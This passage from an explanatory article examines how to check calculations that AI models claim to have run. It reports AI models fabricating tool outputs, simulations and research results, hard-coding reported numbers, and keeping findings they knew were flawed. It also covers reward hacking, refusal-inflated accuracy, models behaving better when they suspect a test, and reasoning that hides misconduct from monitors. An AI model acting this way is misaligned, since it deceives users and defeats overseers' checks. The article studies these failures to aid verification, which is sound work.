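If a model scores 0.7 for admitting that it did not run a calculation, the grader must catch more than 30% of false claims to have run one for honesty to score higher on average. A grader who sees only the final text may catch almost none.

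The comparison between o1 and o1-preview gives this account some support. OpenAI trained o1 with these rewards but skipped that stage for o1-preview, and o1 made about twice as many false claims. But o1 may also have had other training that o1-preview lacked, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the rewards. Halstead and Westover also consider another explanation, that a model might take a demand for thousands of divisions by hand as an invitation to pretend. If so, they expect a larger model trained on the same rules to deceive less often.

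Rewards that ignore the reasoning can't be the only cause, because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were inventing program output in 2023, before OpenAI released its reasoning models. But those older models were trained on human ratings. O'Brien and colleagues cite research in which such training made responses more convincing without making them more correct, so a broader version of the argument could still apply.

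Transluce suggested a second possible cause, which is that OpenAI's o-series models discarded their reasoning between conversation turns. When a user later asked how o3 had obtained a number, the model had access to the number but not the work behind it, and may have made up a plausible account. This fits the long defences o3 gave when challenged, but not the o3-mini case, where the model gave the false assurance in the same response as the answer, while its reasoning was still available.

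A third explanation is imitation. Language models learn from text by people who run code, and in tutorials and forum posts the output usually follows the program. A model that continues this pattern will write an output block whether or not anything ran. The laptop in the o3 transcripts suggests imitation, since a human programmer would have one. In the chatbot study, a user ran the chatbot's script, which counted 6,565,536 parameters in a neural network, and asked why the chatbot had said 7,155,072. It replied that manual calculations are "prone to human error", which also suggests imitation. This evidence is circumstantial. A stronger test would compare models trained with and without text by people who run code.

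Qiu and colleagues propose instruction drift as an explanation for fabrication in long tasks. An agent reads the ban on typed-in results at the start, but the ban influences it less after many rounds of writing and debugging. They infer this from the agents' behavior and did not test it separately. Rewards for finished work would also encourage these shortcuts. Repeating the ban just before the agent writes its data files would help separate the two explanations, because it should reduce fabrication if drift is the main cause.

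### Are false claims becoming rarer?

On developers' tests, newer models make far fewer false claims about their work. OpenAI checked how often models misrepresented completed actions, access to tools, verification or work still under way in their final reports on coding tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol did so four times as often as its successor, GPT-6 Astra. In another test, models had no search tool for a task that normally required one. Sol failed to acknowledge the missing tool ten times as often as Astra.

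Tests of Anthropic's Claude models show similar falls. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, covers prompts that require abilities the model lacks. Earlier models often invented tool calls and results, as if a database or command line had responded, whereas Mythos Preview said it lacked the tool and offered an alternative. Digital Applied (2026), an agency's review of the June system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, gives rates of dishonesty in models' summaries of coding work. The table lists these results with two more from OpenAI's card.

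| Test | Earlier model | Later model |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated when a prompt called for a missing ability | Claude Opus 4.6: 74.0% | Claude Mythos Preview: 15.2% |
| Summarised coding work dishonestly | Claude Sonnet 4.6: 65.2% | June 2026 release: 4.6% |
| Falsified data labels in a simulated research task | GPT-5.6 Sol: 36% | GPT-6 Astra: 0.17% |
| Received a lower-severity misconduct flag in simulated coding work | GPT-5.6 Sol: 19.5% | GPT-6 Astra: 13.6% |

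The trend has not been steady. Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated on 64.9% of the prompts in the first row, a lower rate than the later Opus 4.6. The percentages also don't estimate how often users encounter false claims. OpenAI, for example, chose its coding-report tasks to provoke dishonesty and left out the standard instructions its own products use to discourage it.

The last row covers many kinds of misconduct, but OpenAI reports that flags for deception and concealed uncertainty both fell. Some of the decline may also be due to missed misconduct, because the monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information there.

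Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. Apollo Research, the outside evaluator that ran the data-label test, found mentions of being evaluated in Astra's reasoning in 41.1% of samples at one high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the highest. Apollo therefore doesn't consider the low rates of misbehaviour substantial evidence about how well the model is aligned.

Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) is less likely than its previous models to claim falsely that it has completed a task. *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026) describes six recurring kinds of failure in the earlier Mythos 5, based on 886 real sessions inside the company. The model presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. Multiplying out the formula in the sample-size answer would have been such a check.

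## How can a reported calculation be checked?

Some checks on a reported calculation require only the text of the answer. Others require a computer, and the most thorough require the work's artifacts, which are files such as code, logs, data and outputs. The table shows how each check would turn out for the sample-size answer.

| Check | What it needs | The 1,900 users per group | The reported simulation |
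|---|---|---|---|
| Units, limits and order of magnitude | The text | Looks fine | Looks fine |
| Recomputation from the stated inputs | The text and a calculator | Wrong, about 3,840 | 80.2% is wrong for 1,900 users, but a faulty simulation may have run |
| Independent simulation | A computer | Wrong, power is about 50% | The same |
| Comparison with code, logs and outputs | A complete set of artifacts | May show where the error entered | Never ran |

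### Checks that need only the text

The quickest check is whether the units are consistent. Every quantity in the sample-size formula is a plain number, so the result is a count of users, as it should be. If the model had mixed units by entering the difference as 2 percentage points but leaving the variances as fractions, the formula would give an absurd result of 7.84 × 0.1956 / 2², or 0.38 users.

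A reader can also try a formula on simple or extreme cases. As the two conversion rates approach each other, the required sample should grow without limit. Swapping the two rates should not change the result, because the test treats both pages alike. A formula that used only the old page's variance would fail this check, giving 1,764 users in one order and 2,070 in the other. A formula that used the average of the two variances would also be wrong but would pass, because it gives 1,917 in either order. The formula in the sample-size answer passes all these tests because it is correct, and the error is only in the number that follows it.

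Checking the order of magnitude catches larger errors but can miss smaller ones. Fei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch*, had an AI judge audit research done by other AI agents, and told it to make a rough check of size and units every time. Their examples of errors caught this way include a contact area between a protein and DNA of 47 square ångströms, where more than 1,000 would be normal. But one agent's weather program divided by the number of latitudes (121) instead of the number of longitudes (240), which inflated the forecast error by a factor of √(240/121), or 1.41, from about 26.9 metres to 37.9. A rough check can miss this because both figures look reasonable, as do 1,900 and 3,840.

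Recomputing the result from the answer's own inputs is much more sensitive, since it gives about 3,840 instead of 1,900. The reader can also work backwards from 1,900 to the power it would give:

power ≈ Φ(|p₂ − p₁| / √([p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / n) − 1.96)

Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x. With n = 1,900, the square root is 0.01015, and dividing 0.02 by it gives 1.97. Subtracting 1.96 leaves about 0.01, so the power is Φ(0.01), or 50.4%.

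The 80.2% figure also can't have come from a correct simulation of 1,900 users per group, because with 10,000 runs it would be about 60 standard errors too high. The model could still have run a faulty simulation, or a correct one with a different sample size.

Occasionally a reader can use the text alone to disprove a claim about what a model did. If the answer had reported 80.2% from 250 runs, the claim would be false, because 200 successes give 80.0% and 201 give 80.4%. With 10,000 runs, every percentage with one decimal place is possible.

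### Running an independent calculation

A simulation can test the sample size without using the formula at all. This short Python program invents 10,000 experiments with known conversion rates and counts how often the test detects the difference:

```python
import numpy as np
rng = np.random.default_rng(1)

def power(n, p1=0.10, p2=0.12, runs=10_000):
    old = rng.binomial(n, p1, runs) / n
    new = rng.binomial(n, p2, runs) / n
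    se = np.sqrt(old*(1-old)/n + new*(1-new)/n)
    return np.mean(np.abs(new - old) / se > 1.96)

print(power(1_900), power(3_840))
```

For each experiment, the program draws the number of buyers on each page, converts it to a rate, and compares the difference between the two rates with its standard error. By the power formula, the two printed values should be close to 0.50 and 0.80. Setting both rates to 0.10 tests the program itself, since about 5% of those experiments should show a significant difference by chance.

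The simulation can't repeat a mistake in the sample-size formula because it never uses the formula. But it uses the same inputs, so if 10% were the wrong conversion rate for the shop, both calculations would be wrong in the same way. Asking a second model to redo the calculation is a weaker check, because different models can make the same mistake, as they did on Ran and colleagues' problems.

Whoever repeats a calculation should preferably do so before seeing the reported answer. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026) had AI agents rewrite the analyses of 48 social-science papers from the original data and a description of the methods. In early versions, the agents could see the published results and often copied them. The final system blanks out every number in the results tables before the agents start.

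Under those conditions, 91% of the regression coefficients (the numbers that measure how strongly one variable goes with another) from the best setup had the same sign as the published ones, and over 80% were within 1.96 original standard errors of the published values. People had already confirmed that the papers' own code reproduced their results, so most of the remaining differences came from the agents, missing data or unclear descriptions. If a repeated calculation disagrees with a reported number, either one may be wrong.

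An agent checking a calculation may make up its results even when the expected answers are hidden. In *The Last Human-Written Paper*, Liu, Pei and colleagues (2026) had agents reproduce experiments from 15 machine-learning papers, once from the paper and its code and once from a more structured package of the same research. They masked the expected numbers, but 3 of the 30 runs contained fabricated results.

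Recomputation tests the result but not the claim about how the model got it. Checking that claim takes the artifacts.

### Comparing the report with the files

Fei and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind of checking. They gave each of eight AI agents 100 tasks drawn from published research in seven fields. Each agent was a language model paired with software that let it run code and search files. For each task, the agent planned a study, carried it out, wrote a report and reviewed its own work. A judge based on Claude Opus 5 then examined the code, logs, data and report from each of the 800 runs, and could rerun calculations.

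In one run, DeepSeek V4 Pro compared two historical texts on heredity and environment. Its report described a "robustness check" that had catalogued 30 passages from one text and 14 from the other. The code contained no such catalogue, only 10 features for one text and 11 for the other, each of which the agent had scored by hand as 0, 0.5 or 1. A separate AI grader, which never compared the report with the code, gave the work full marks on every criterion.

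This closely resembles the invented simulation in the sample-size answer. Both checks include specific numbers and seem to confirm the main result, and nothing in the text would give a reader reason to doubt either.

A number can also match a recomputation even though no program produced it. GPT-5 mini reported that removing half the connections in a small neural network cut its energy use to about 596 picojoules, half of the original 1,191.4. But the agent's data file lists 1,191.4 for both versions. The agent had halved the figure while writing the report, assuming that the hardware would skip the missing connections.

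The table shows how often the judge found four kinds of mismatch. Each model did all 100 tasks.

| Problem | All 800 runs | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code differs from the described method | 72.1% | GPT-5 mini, 54% | Qwen3.7 Max, 87% |
| Claims that no code run or log supports | 60.5% | Claude Sonnet 5, 46% | Qwen3.7 Max, 77% |
| Invented method steps or citations | 39.0% | Claude Opus 4.8, 14% | GPT-5 mini, 66% |
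| Invented results | 15.6% | Claude Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5, 3% | Qwen3.7 Max, 36% |

Invented results were much rarer than unsupported claims, and their frequency depended far more on the model. Fei and colleagues think stronger models alone are unlikely to eliminate unsupported claims. The agents already have the ability and the files to catch such claims, but nothing requires them to compare the report with the files before submitting it.

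In 82.5% of runs, the agent identified a severe flaw in its own work and delivered the result without fixing it. One agent reported that its simple forecasting model beat a neural network by 22.4%. In its own review, the agent called this finding "uninterpretable" because the network had barely learned anything, but it left the 22.4% figure in the abstract.

### How reliable is a judge that reads the files?

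Three experts labelled 50 of the runs, which allowed Fei and colleagues to compare their judge with a simpler one. The simpler judge was also Claude Opus 5, but it saw only the transcript and answered in a single step. They measured agreement with the experts using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

| Compared with the experts | Raw agreement | κ | Share of real problems found |
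|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with the transcript only | 84.6% | 0.53 | 63.5% |
| Judge with all the artifacts | 92.1% | 0.75 | 80.7% |

The first judge's 84.6% agreement is less impressive than it looks, because its κ of 0.53 implies that chance alone would produce about 67% agreement. The experts' agreement with each other reached 0.85 in their final round of labelling.

Fei and colleagues credit the improvement to the artifacts, but the second judge had other advantages. It could run code, followed a detailed set of rules, and had to redo its analysis if an automatic check found it too thin. A fairer test would give both judges the same rules and time, and vary only their access to the artifacts. The experts also refined the list of problems while labelling these 50 runs, so agreement on new runs might be lower.

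The judge was instructed to report 25 to 40 separate issues per run, with fewer allowed for very limited runs. Such a quota could encourage weak accusations and inflate the rates in the earlier table, but on the 50 labelled runs the judge missed slightly more problems than it wrongly reported. The 60.5% is therefore a reasonable rough estimate, though Fei and colleagues don't report the judge's accuracy for each kind of problem.

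### When code exists but the result does not come from it

Finding a simulation in an agent's code doesn't prove that the simulation produced the reported number. One agent in Fei and colleagues' study had to search for the best design for correcting errors in a quantum computer. Its program contained a real search but by default returned an answer written into the code. The search ran only if someone changed a setting, which the automatic grader never did. A checker had to trace which part of the program ran.

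A log can mislead in the same way. A script with the single line `print("Power: 80.2%")` would run without errors and produce a genuine log containing the expected figure. Programmers call a result typed directly into the code "hard-coded".

Kohler and colleagues used GPT-5.4-mini to search their agents' scripts for hard-coded results, which are numbers that appeared in the output as statistical findings but had not been calculated from the data. A program may contain typed numbers for good reasons, such as the 0.10 and 0.12 in the simulation above, so the audit had to account for each number's purpose.

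Of the 335 runs that the audit could classify, 293 were clean and 42 (12.5%) had at least some sign of hard-coding. The clean runs were somewhat closer to the published results, averaging about a C on the study's grading scale, while the others averaged between a C and a D. So hard-coding apparently didn't help the agents score well, perhaps because they couldn't see the right answers. The comparison doesn't show that it hurt them, though, because agents may have typed in numbers mostly on difficult papers, where they would have scored badly anyway.

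### Could a signed record settle the matter?

Keita and Homan (2026), in *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results*, want researchers to submit a record of each experiment that they cannot alter or deny afterwards. To show why, they print two tables of results for the same language-processing task and ask the reader to pick the real one. The best model is 94.7% accurate in the first table and 91.3% in the second. Both tables are invented, so even a skilled reader could not pick correctly. Keita and Homan didn't test how well reviewers can tell real results from invented ones.

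K-Veritas is a tool that records a calculation so that others can check it. The researcher runs a program through the tool, which saves the printed output, samples the computer's activity every second, and calculates a hash of each source file. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. The tool combines everything into one hash and sends it to an outside service, which signs it with a key that the researcher never holds. Anyone can then check the signature, and changing a single character of the recorded output would invalidate it.

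The mathematical guarantee is strong but narrow:

P(an altered record passes the check) ≤ P(forging the signature) + P(finding two records with the same hash)

Both probabilities on the right are practically zero. The guarantee is only that the record matches the run the tool observed. The run may still have used a poor method, as four versions of the sample-size answer show.

| What the model did | What a signed record would show |
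|---|---|
| Ran nothing and invented 80.2% | The model has no record to present |
| Simulated 1,900 users per group, got 50%, and reported 80.2% | The report doesn't match the recorded output |
| Ran a script that only prints "80.2%" | The record is genuine, and only reading the code exposes the trick |
| Simulated visitors to the new page only, treating the old page's 10% as exact | The record is genuine, and the method is wrong |

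In the last case, the code, log and signature would all be authentic, but the simulation would leave out one group's variance, just as the calculation of the recommended sample size did. It would therefore give a power of about 81% with 1,900 visitors and seem to confirm that sample size.

A similar error appeared in Fei and colleagues' study. MiniMax M3 actually ran a power calculation and reported 23%, but its code multiplied one term by an extra factor of six. The usual method gives about 8% to 14%. The report matched the code, so comparing the two would not reveal the error, and in its own review the agent called the calculation the paper's "strongest contribution". Keita and Homan acknowledge this limit, writing that a badly designed experiment is still badly designed even when its numbers are verified.

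K-Veritas also compares a reported result with the computer's activity, which should expose someone who claims to have trained a large model but barely used the processor. This comparison is little help with short calculations. The tool's published record of one 1.8-second run includes a note that there was too little activity to judge. The sample-size simulation would probably finish even faster.

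Someone could also run an experiment many times and submit only the best result. Even if the new page made no difference, the manager would have a 64% chance of getting at least one "significant" result in 20 separate tests at the 5% level. K-Veritas counts every run made through it, including failed ones, but not runs made elsewhere. Someone with full control of the operating system could also feed it false information.

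For AI agents, Keita and Homan propose a log in which the system must record every action of certain chosen types before the action can take effect. An agent told to keep its own log could act without making an entry. If the log had no entry for running code, that would prove the simulation in the sample-size answer never happened, but only if the log were complete.

### Cost, randomness and private data

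The sample-size simulation takes almost no time, but repeating a large experiment can be expensive. Liu and colleagues therefore propose three levels of checking. The first takes seconds and checks that the required files exist and that each claim points to an experiment. The second takes minutes and uses an AI "Rigor Auditor" that reads the files without running any code. The third takes hours or days and repeats the most important experiments on a smaller scale, which can show whether one method beats another but usually not the exact size of the difference.

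The Rigor Auditor scores the work from 1 to 5 on six qualities, including whether the evidence is relevant to the claims. Separately, it lists any flaws and marks the worst as critical. The overall grade depends on the average score and a minimum score for each quality, so a critical flaw lowers the grade only if the auditor also lowers a score. If one score fell from 5 to 2 and the rest stayed at 5, the average would still be 4.5, and only the minimum could prevent a high grade. It therefore helps to read the list of flaws along with the grade.

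Fei and colleagues' judge had up to 90 minutes per run, and longer for some tasks. Its instructions limited full recalculation to numbers that looked suspicious, could not be settled by reading the files, and were easy to reproduce. This is a sensible use of limited time, but the judge may never recheck a wrong number that looks plausible.

Because the simulations use random numbers, two correct simulations of 3,840 users per group, each with 10,000 runs, will usually give power estimates within about 1.1 percentage points of each other. Fixing the random seed, the starting value for the random numbers, makes a program repeat its output exactly if the software is the same. Detecting the error in the sample-size answer takes far less precision, and 100 runs would normally be enough to tell a power of 50% from one of 80%.

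Agents add a different kind of variation, because they may write a different program each time. Kohler and colleagues ran two of their agents three times on 20 papers. Between two runs, values for the same coefficient differed by more than 1.96 of the original standard errors in 25% to 32% of cases. Grades for whole tables were steadier, with more than 80% varying by at most one grade. A single reproduction attempt is therefore weak evidence about any one number.

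Private data makes recomputation harder. An outsider can check the sample size from the two rates alone, but would need the shop's records to check that 10% of visitors buy something. K-Veritas never reads the dataset, so the shop could prove that a particular program printed 10% without revealing its customers' data. The outsider would still have to trust that the records were complete and accurate.

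### When more than one answer is acceptable

Different methods can give slightly different correct answers. The two formulas from the first section give 3,839 and 3,841 users per group, and a common adjustment for buyers coming in whole numbers gives about 3,940. A checker who accepted only 3,840 would reject all three, while one who accepted anything within 5% of 3,840 would pass them and still reject 1,900. A one-sided test, which looks only for an improvement, needs about 3,020 users per group, but that figure doesn't answer the manager's question, which was about a two-sided test.

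Vague instructions can produce much larger differences. One paper in Kohler and colleagues' study didn't explain how its data labelled political parties, so one agent assumed that code 100 meant Democrats and another correctly assumed 200. An AI system used to trace such differences most often attributed them to mismatches between a paper and its code, such as missing details. These attributions are uncertain. Human reviewers confirmed only 33 of 49, and in a separate comparison Claude attributed 44.6% of the differences to the agent, while GPT-5.4 attributed 32.6% to it.

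Some questions have no reference answer. For 70 of their 100 tasks, Fei and colleagues gave the agents no target and judged the work on its rigour and consistency. Artifacts are especially useful for such tasks because they can show whether a program produced a reported number, even when the research question has no definite answer.

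## When do the two scores come apart, and in which direction?

An answer to the manager's question can be right or wrong, and well or badly organised. The table gives four versions of the passage that works out the sample size. In the two correct versions, the model actually ran a simulation with 3,840 users per group, so all twelve claims are true.

| Version | The calculation | Factual precision | Factuality, 1–5 | Coherence, 1–5 |
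|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and clear | "The variances, 0.09 and 0.1056, add up to 0.1956. Multiplying by 7.84 and dividing by 0.0004 gives about 3,840 users per group." | 100% | 5 | 5 |
| Wrong and clear | "The variances are 0.09 and 0.1056. With these values, the formula gives about 1,900 users per group." | 83% | 2 | 5 |
| Correct but disordered | "Then divide by 0.0004. It needs about 3,840 users per group. Peeking early raises the rate of false positives. The variances are 0.09 and 0.1056." | 100% | 5 | 2 |
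| Wrong and disordered | The same, with 1,900 in place of 3,840 | 83% | 2 | 2 |

The ratings are illustrative. The factuality rating assumes an informed judge and, unlike precision, gives more weight to the main result. A rubric in *REFACT* (2026) does the same for models' written reasoning. It gives a 3 to a text with minor unsupported claims but a reliable core, and a 1 to a text whose central claims are unsupported or contradictory. The rubric judges coherence by whether the steps follow logically without contradiction, so a judge that did the multiplication would also mark down the wrong but clear version for coherence.

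Each version has a plausible cause. A model that runs the calculation as code, copies the output and then explains it will tend to be correct and clear. A model that writes the figure without running code can be wrong but clear. A correct but disordered answer might come from an agent that adds results to its report as its tools return them, or from a filter that has deleted sentences. A wrong and disordered answer might come from a weak model, or from a strong one that has lost track of a long session. This is probably less dangerous than a wrong but clear answer, because the disorder gives the manager a reason to doubt it.

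### True claims in a failed argument

An answer can also score high on both factuality and coherence and still mislead. For example, it might say, "Peeking at the results early raises the rate of false positives, so the test needs about 3,840 users per group." Both halves are true, but the "so" is wrong because the figure is calculated from the two conversion rates, the error level and the power, with no adjustment for peeking. A manager who read this might think that having 3,840 users per group made it safe to peek.

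A claim can also be true but answer a different question from the one asked. The figure of 3,020 users per group is correct for a one-sided test, but the manager's two-sided test would have only about 70% power with that many users. If the answer gave no other figure, every claim in it could be true and her test would still be too small.

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) measured how well automatic checkers detect events told in the wrong order. GPT-4o mini split each of 1,303 accurate summaries of books and television episodes into events. A separate algorithm shuffled the events, and GPT-4o mini then retold them as a smooth story in the new order. In one original summary, a man is violent before a break-up, and the woman later goes out with someone else. The shuffled version puts the outing first, so it seems to cause the violence.

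The share of event pairs in the wrong order determines the difficulty. At the hardest level, that share is 5–15%, so a story with five events, which has ten pairs, has only one pair reversed. Annotators checked 200 of the rearranged stories and found 94–98% coherent at each level.

FActScore, which checks each claim separately, scored the accurate summary above the rearranged one about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. GPT-4o mini did better, at 64%, when it judged the whole text at once. None of the other checkers beat that, though a newer model might. FActScore's failure has little to do with the model it uses, because both texts yield nearly the same list of claims and the list does not record their order. Zheng, Lapata and Pan improved on the claim-by-claim methods by more than eight points with a checker that also verifies the order of events.

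*SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, notes that a logically sound claim can still mislead, because readers infer more than the premises support. Splitting a text into claims can keep each one true but lose what the text implied. The survey adds that this problem matters less for arithmetic claims, and cites a system that used a logic solver to check financial claims against company filings and accepted none of 600 false ones.

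*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) proposes a stricter standard for reasoning than the truth of each claim. An answer is coherently factual if each claim follows from the claims before it, the question and accepted background knowledge. The correct but disordered answer would fail this test, as would the one with the false "so". But the definition does not require relevance, so the figure for a one-sided test could pass.

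### Why the correlation is hard to interpret

Two problems distort the correlation between coherence and factuality scores across many answers, in opposite directions, which makes it hard to learn from the correlation how the two are related.

The first is that recent models' coherence scores bunch near the top of the scale. Imagine a large set of answers, from weak and strong models, in which the two qualities have a correlation of r = 0.6. Coherence then accounts for r², or 36%, of the variation in factuality, and other causes account for 64%. Now keep only the answers from recent models, and let u be the spread of their coherence scores divided by the spread in the full set. If u is 0.25, the part that coherence accounts for shrinks to 0.36 × 0.25² = 0.0225, while the other 0.64 stays the same. The new correlation is the square root of 0.0225 / (0.0225 + 0.64), or about 0.18. In general:

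r′ = ru / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

With half the original spread, the correlation would be 0.35, and with a tenth of it, 0.07, even though the underlying relationship is the same. Statisticians call this range restriction. The formula assumes a straight-line relationship with equal scatter at every level, and it is only approximate if the answers still differ in quality but the scale stops at 5.

The second problem is the halo effect, which raises the correlation because a judge's general impression enters both scores. Let h be the variance that this impression adds to each score, relative to the variance of the quality itself. If the true correlation is r, the observed one is:

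(r + h) / (1 + h)

With h = 0.5, scores for two unrelated qualities would have a correlation of 0.33. With no halo, a true correlation of 0.82 would also appear as 0.33 if the spread of coherence scores had shrunk to a quarter of its original size. An observed correlation of 0.33 is therefore not enough to tell whether the qualities are unrelated or closely related.

The four versions of the sample-size answer change one quality at a time, which is more informative. If a judge lowers the factuality rating when only the order of the sentences changes, that suggests a halo effect, since the claims are the same. If it lowers the coherence rating when only the figure changes, it may have done the multiplication and found the contradiction, so one would need to read its explanation to tell whether this is also a halo effect.

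### Training for approval

Optimisation can also make the two scores diverge. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a language model to earn high scores from a reward model, which predicts people's ratings. If raters can judge clarity more easily than correctness, RLHF may make answers clearer without making them more correct.

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this with two small models. One chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the first model's answers, with three minutes per answer, and 10 students judged the programs, with ten minutes per program. Both groups saw outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which was which.

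| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general human preferences | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, passing two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training barely changed correctness. Wen and colleagues found that before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers to the questions often contradicted themselves, for example by defending one option and then concluding with the other. After training, these arguments were more consistent, so evaluators had fewer contradictions to help them spot wrong answers.

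Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the code cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward model did not see the story at all. When they reran the experiment with the general reward model, the language model learned to choose the same option, either A or B, about 98% of the time.

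Chandna and colleagues then used a newer model, had it reason before answering, and gave it and the reward model the full story. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, and the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. When they cut the stories short again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed near chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, however, so the missing text was not the only cause of the original result. They reran only one of the three experiments and did not repeat the human evaluation, and they still consider the underlying risk plausible.

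*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes the original researchers' reply. They argue that real raters with limited time can't check a long article either, and that popular training software commonly cuts long texts. This is a fair defence of the experiment as a study of training with a judge that can't see the evidence, but increases of 18 to 24 points are not a good estimate for developers whose reward models can see it.

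Wen and colleagues also trained models on correctness alone, which improved correctness but raised human approval only slightly or lowered it. On the questions, the explanations were generally unconvincing, and evaluators often chose "not sure". Rewarding only the result can therefore push a model towards correct but poorly explained answers.

### Training for factuality

Several methods train models directly for factuality. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt five of them: FLAME, FactAlign, KnowRL, FactGRPO and FAITH. They could not fully reproduce any method's published results. They then applied each method to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and compared the trained models with the original. The table gives the results for biographies, including precision after a filter removes credit for irrelevant claims.

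| Model | Claims per answer | Precision | Recall | Precision after the relevance filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.6 | 35.1% | 47.2% | 28.3% |
| FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 43.6% | 29.4% |
| FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 46.8% | 28.4% |
| KnowRL | 29.8 | 28.1% | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| FactGRPO | 25.4 | 34.2% | 46.6% | 30.1% |
| FAITH | 0.6 | 37.4% | 1.9% | 37.2% |

FAITH has the highest precision because its answers are very short. Its biographies averaged 3 words, down from 274, probably because it trains on short answers to factual questions. FactGRPO made the only other significant gain. After the relevance filter, its combined score for precision and recall on biographies was 1.7 points above the original model's.

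A model's accuracy score can also rise because it refuses more questions. On 500 short questions, the reported accuracy of KnowRL's published model, which excludes refusals, rose from 2.0% before training to 5.7% after. But the share of questions it declined rose from 10% to 93%, and its correct answers fell from nine to two.

FactGRPO's reward depends mainly on the number of supported claims, so true but irrelevant claims can raise it. When asked about the garden designer Diego Suarez, one version of the model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained what garden designers do. This answer received 0.93 out of 1 for the factuality part of the reward and zero for the relevance part. Amatya and colleagues call this reward hacking and report such filler in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies. However, the other methods that produce long answers had filler in up to 46% of theirs, so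 the comparison does not show that this reward made filler more common.

The study did not rate coherence, but some of its measurements relate to readability. A smaller model that the researchers trained with FactAlign averaged 593 words per answer instead of 705. The share of answers that repeated a sentence at least three times fell from 33% to 19%. But the answers contained 10.0 claims per 100 words instead of 7.7, and unsupported claims grew faster than supported ones.

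The reconstruction of FLAME, which used a 70-billion-parameter model, shows the clearest sign of a trade-off. An LLM judge compared each version's answers with those of a baseline version that had ordinary preference training, so the baseline scores 50% by definition.

| Training | Factual precision on biographies | Answers preferred by the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Example answers only | 53.9% | 26.1% |
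| Example answers, then ordinary preference training | 51.6% | 50.0% |
| Examples chosen for factuality | 54.6% | 19.3% |
| Examples chosen for factuality, then preference training that rewards it | 54.2% | 37.7% |

After ordinary preference training, the judge preferred the answers much more often, but they were slightly less factual. FLAME's full method kept nearly all the precision, but the judge preferred its answers less often than the 51.2% reported in the original paper. This evidence is only suggestive, because the judge's preference covers more than coherence and the researchers had to replace some unreleased parts of the method.

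The absence of clear gains also does not prove that the methods fail. Amatya and colleagues trained each method only once, on a small model and often for less time than the original researchers did. Their FactGRPO run had about a tenth as much training as the published run. The measurements were noisy too. Two annotators found that the automatic checker was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected, and checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search lowered precision by about 20 points.

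### Deleting doubtful claims

A developer can filter a model's answers instead of retraining it. Conformal filtering scores each claim by how well the evidence seems to support it and deletes claims that score below a threshold. The developer uses labeled answers to set the threshold so that a chosen share of filtered answers, such as 95%, should contain no unsupported claims.

Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, applied this to GPT-6 Luna, which could search a document collection up to three times per question. On one set of 60 questions, 65% of the unfiltered answers were fully supported. With a 95% target, only 17% of the answers still had any content after filtering, and 89% of those were fully supported.

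An empty answer contains no unsupported claims, so the method counts it as fully supported. With empty answers included, about 98% of answers count as fully supported, but the share of questions that received a non-empty answer with no unsupported claims fell from 65% to about 15%. *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?* (2026) therefore recommends also reporting how many answers are non-empty and how many contain enough correct information to answer the question.

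Partial deletion causes subtler damage. In an algebra problem from Rubin-Toles and colleagues, a model calculates the slope of a line in two ways, sets the results equal and solves for an unknown. An older filter deletes the second slope but keeps the next step, which depends on it. Something similar could happen to the correct sample-size answer if a filter found no web page to support "the variance at 12% is 0.1056" and deleted it. The answer of 3,840 would still be correct, but a manager who tried to check it with the one remaining variance would get 1,764 and might wrongly reject 3,840.

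Rubin-Toles and colleagues use a language model to map which steps in a solution depend on which, and keep a step only if everything it depends on is also kept. When GPT models completed the filtered solutions, their error rate fell from 28% to 10% at the strictest setting, compared with 26% with the older filter. But the new filter could not add a missing result. With a 90% target, only 64% of the error-free solutions from either filter contained the correct final answer.

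Deleting a condition can be worse than deleting a step. *The Deliberative Illusion* (2026), a study of discussions between language models, notes that losing caveats or counterevidence can make the remaining facts misleading. For example, if a filter removed the two conversion rates from the sample-size answer, 3,840 would look like a general rule for sample size.

A system can also make a doubtful claim less specific. *Answer Only as Precisely as Justified* (2026) tested this on LongFact, where the original answers had a precision of 92.3%. Deleting doubtful claims raised it to 98.8%. Replacing them with vaguer versions where possible gave almost the same precision, 98.7%, and did better on a measure that also rewards keeping detail. In the sample-size answer, "a few thousand users per group" would be true and would leave no gap in the text, but the manager would still need the exact figure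 to plan her test.

### Combining the scores

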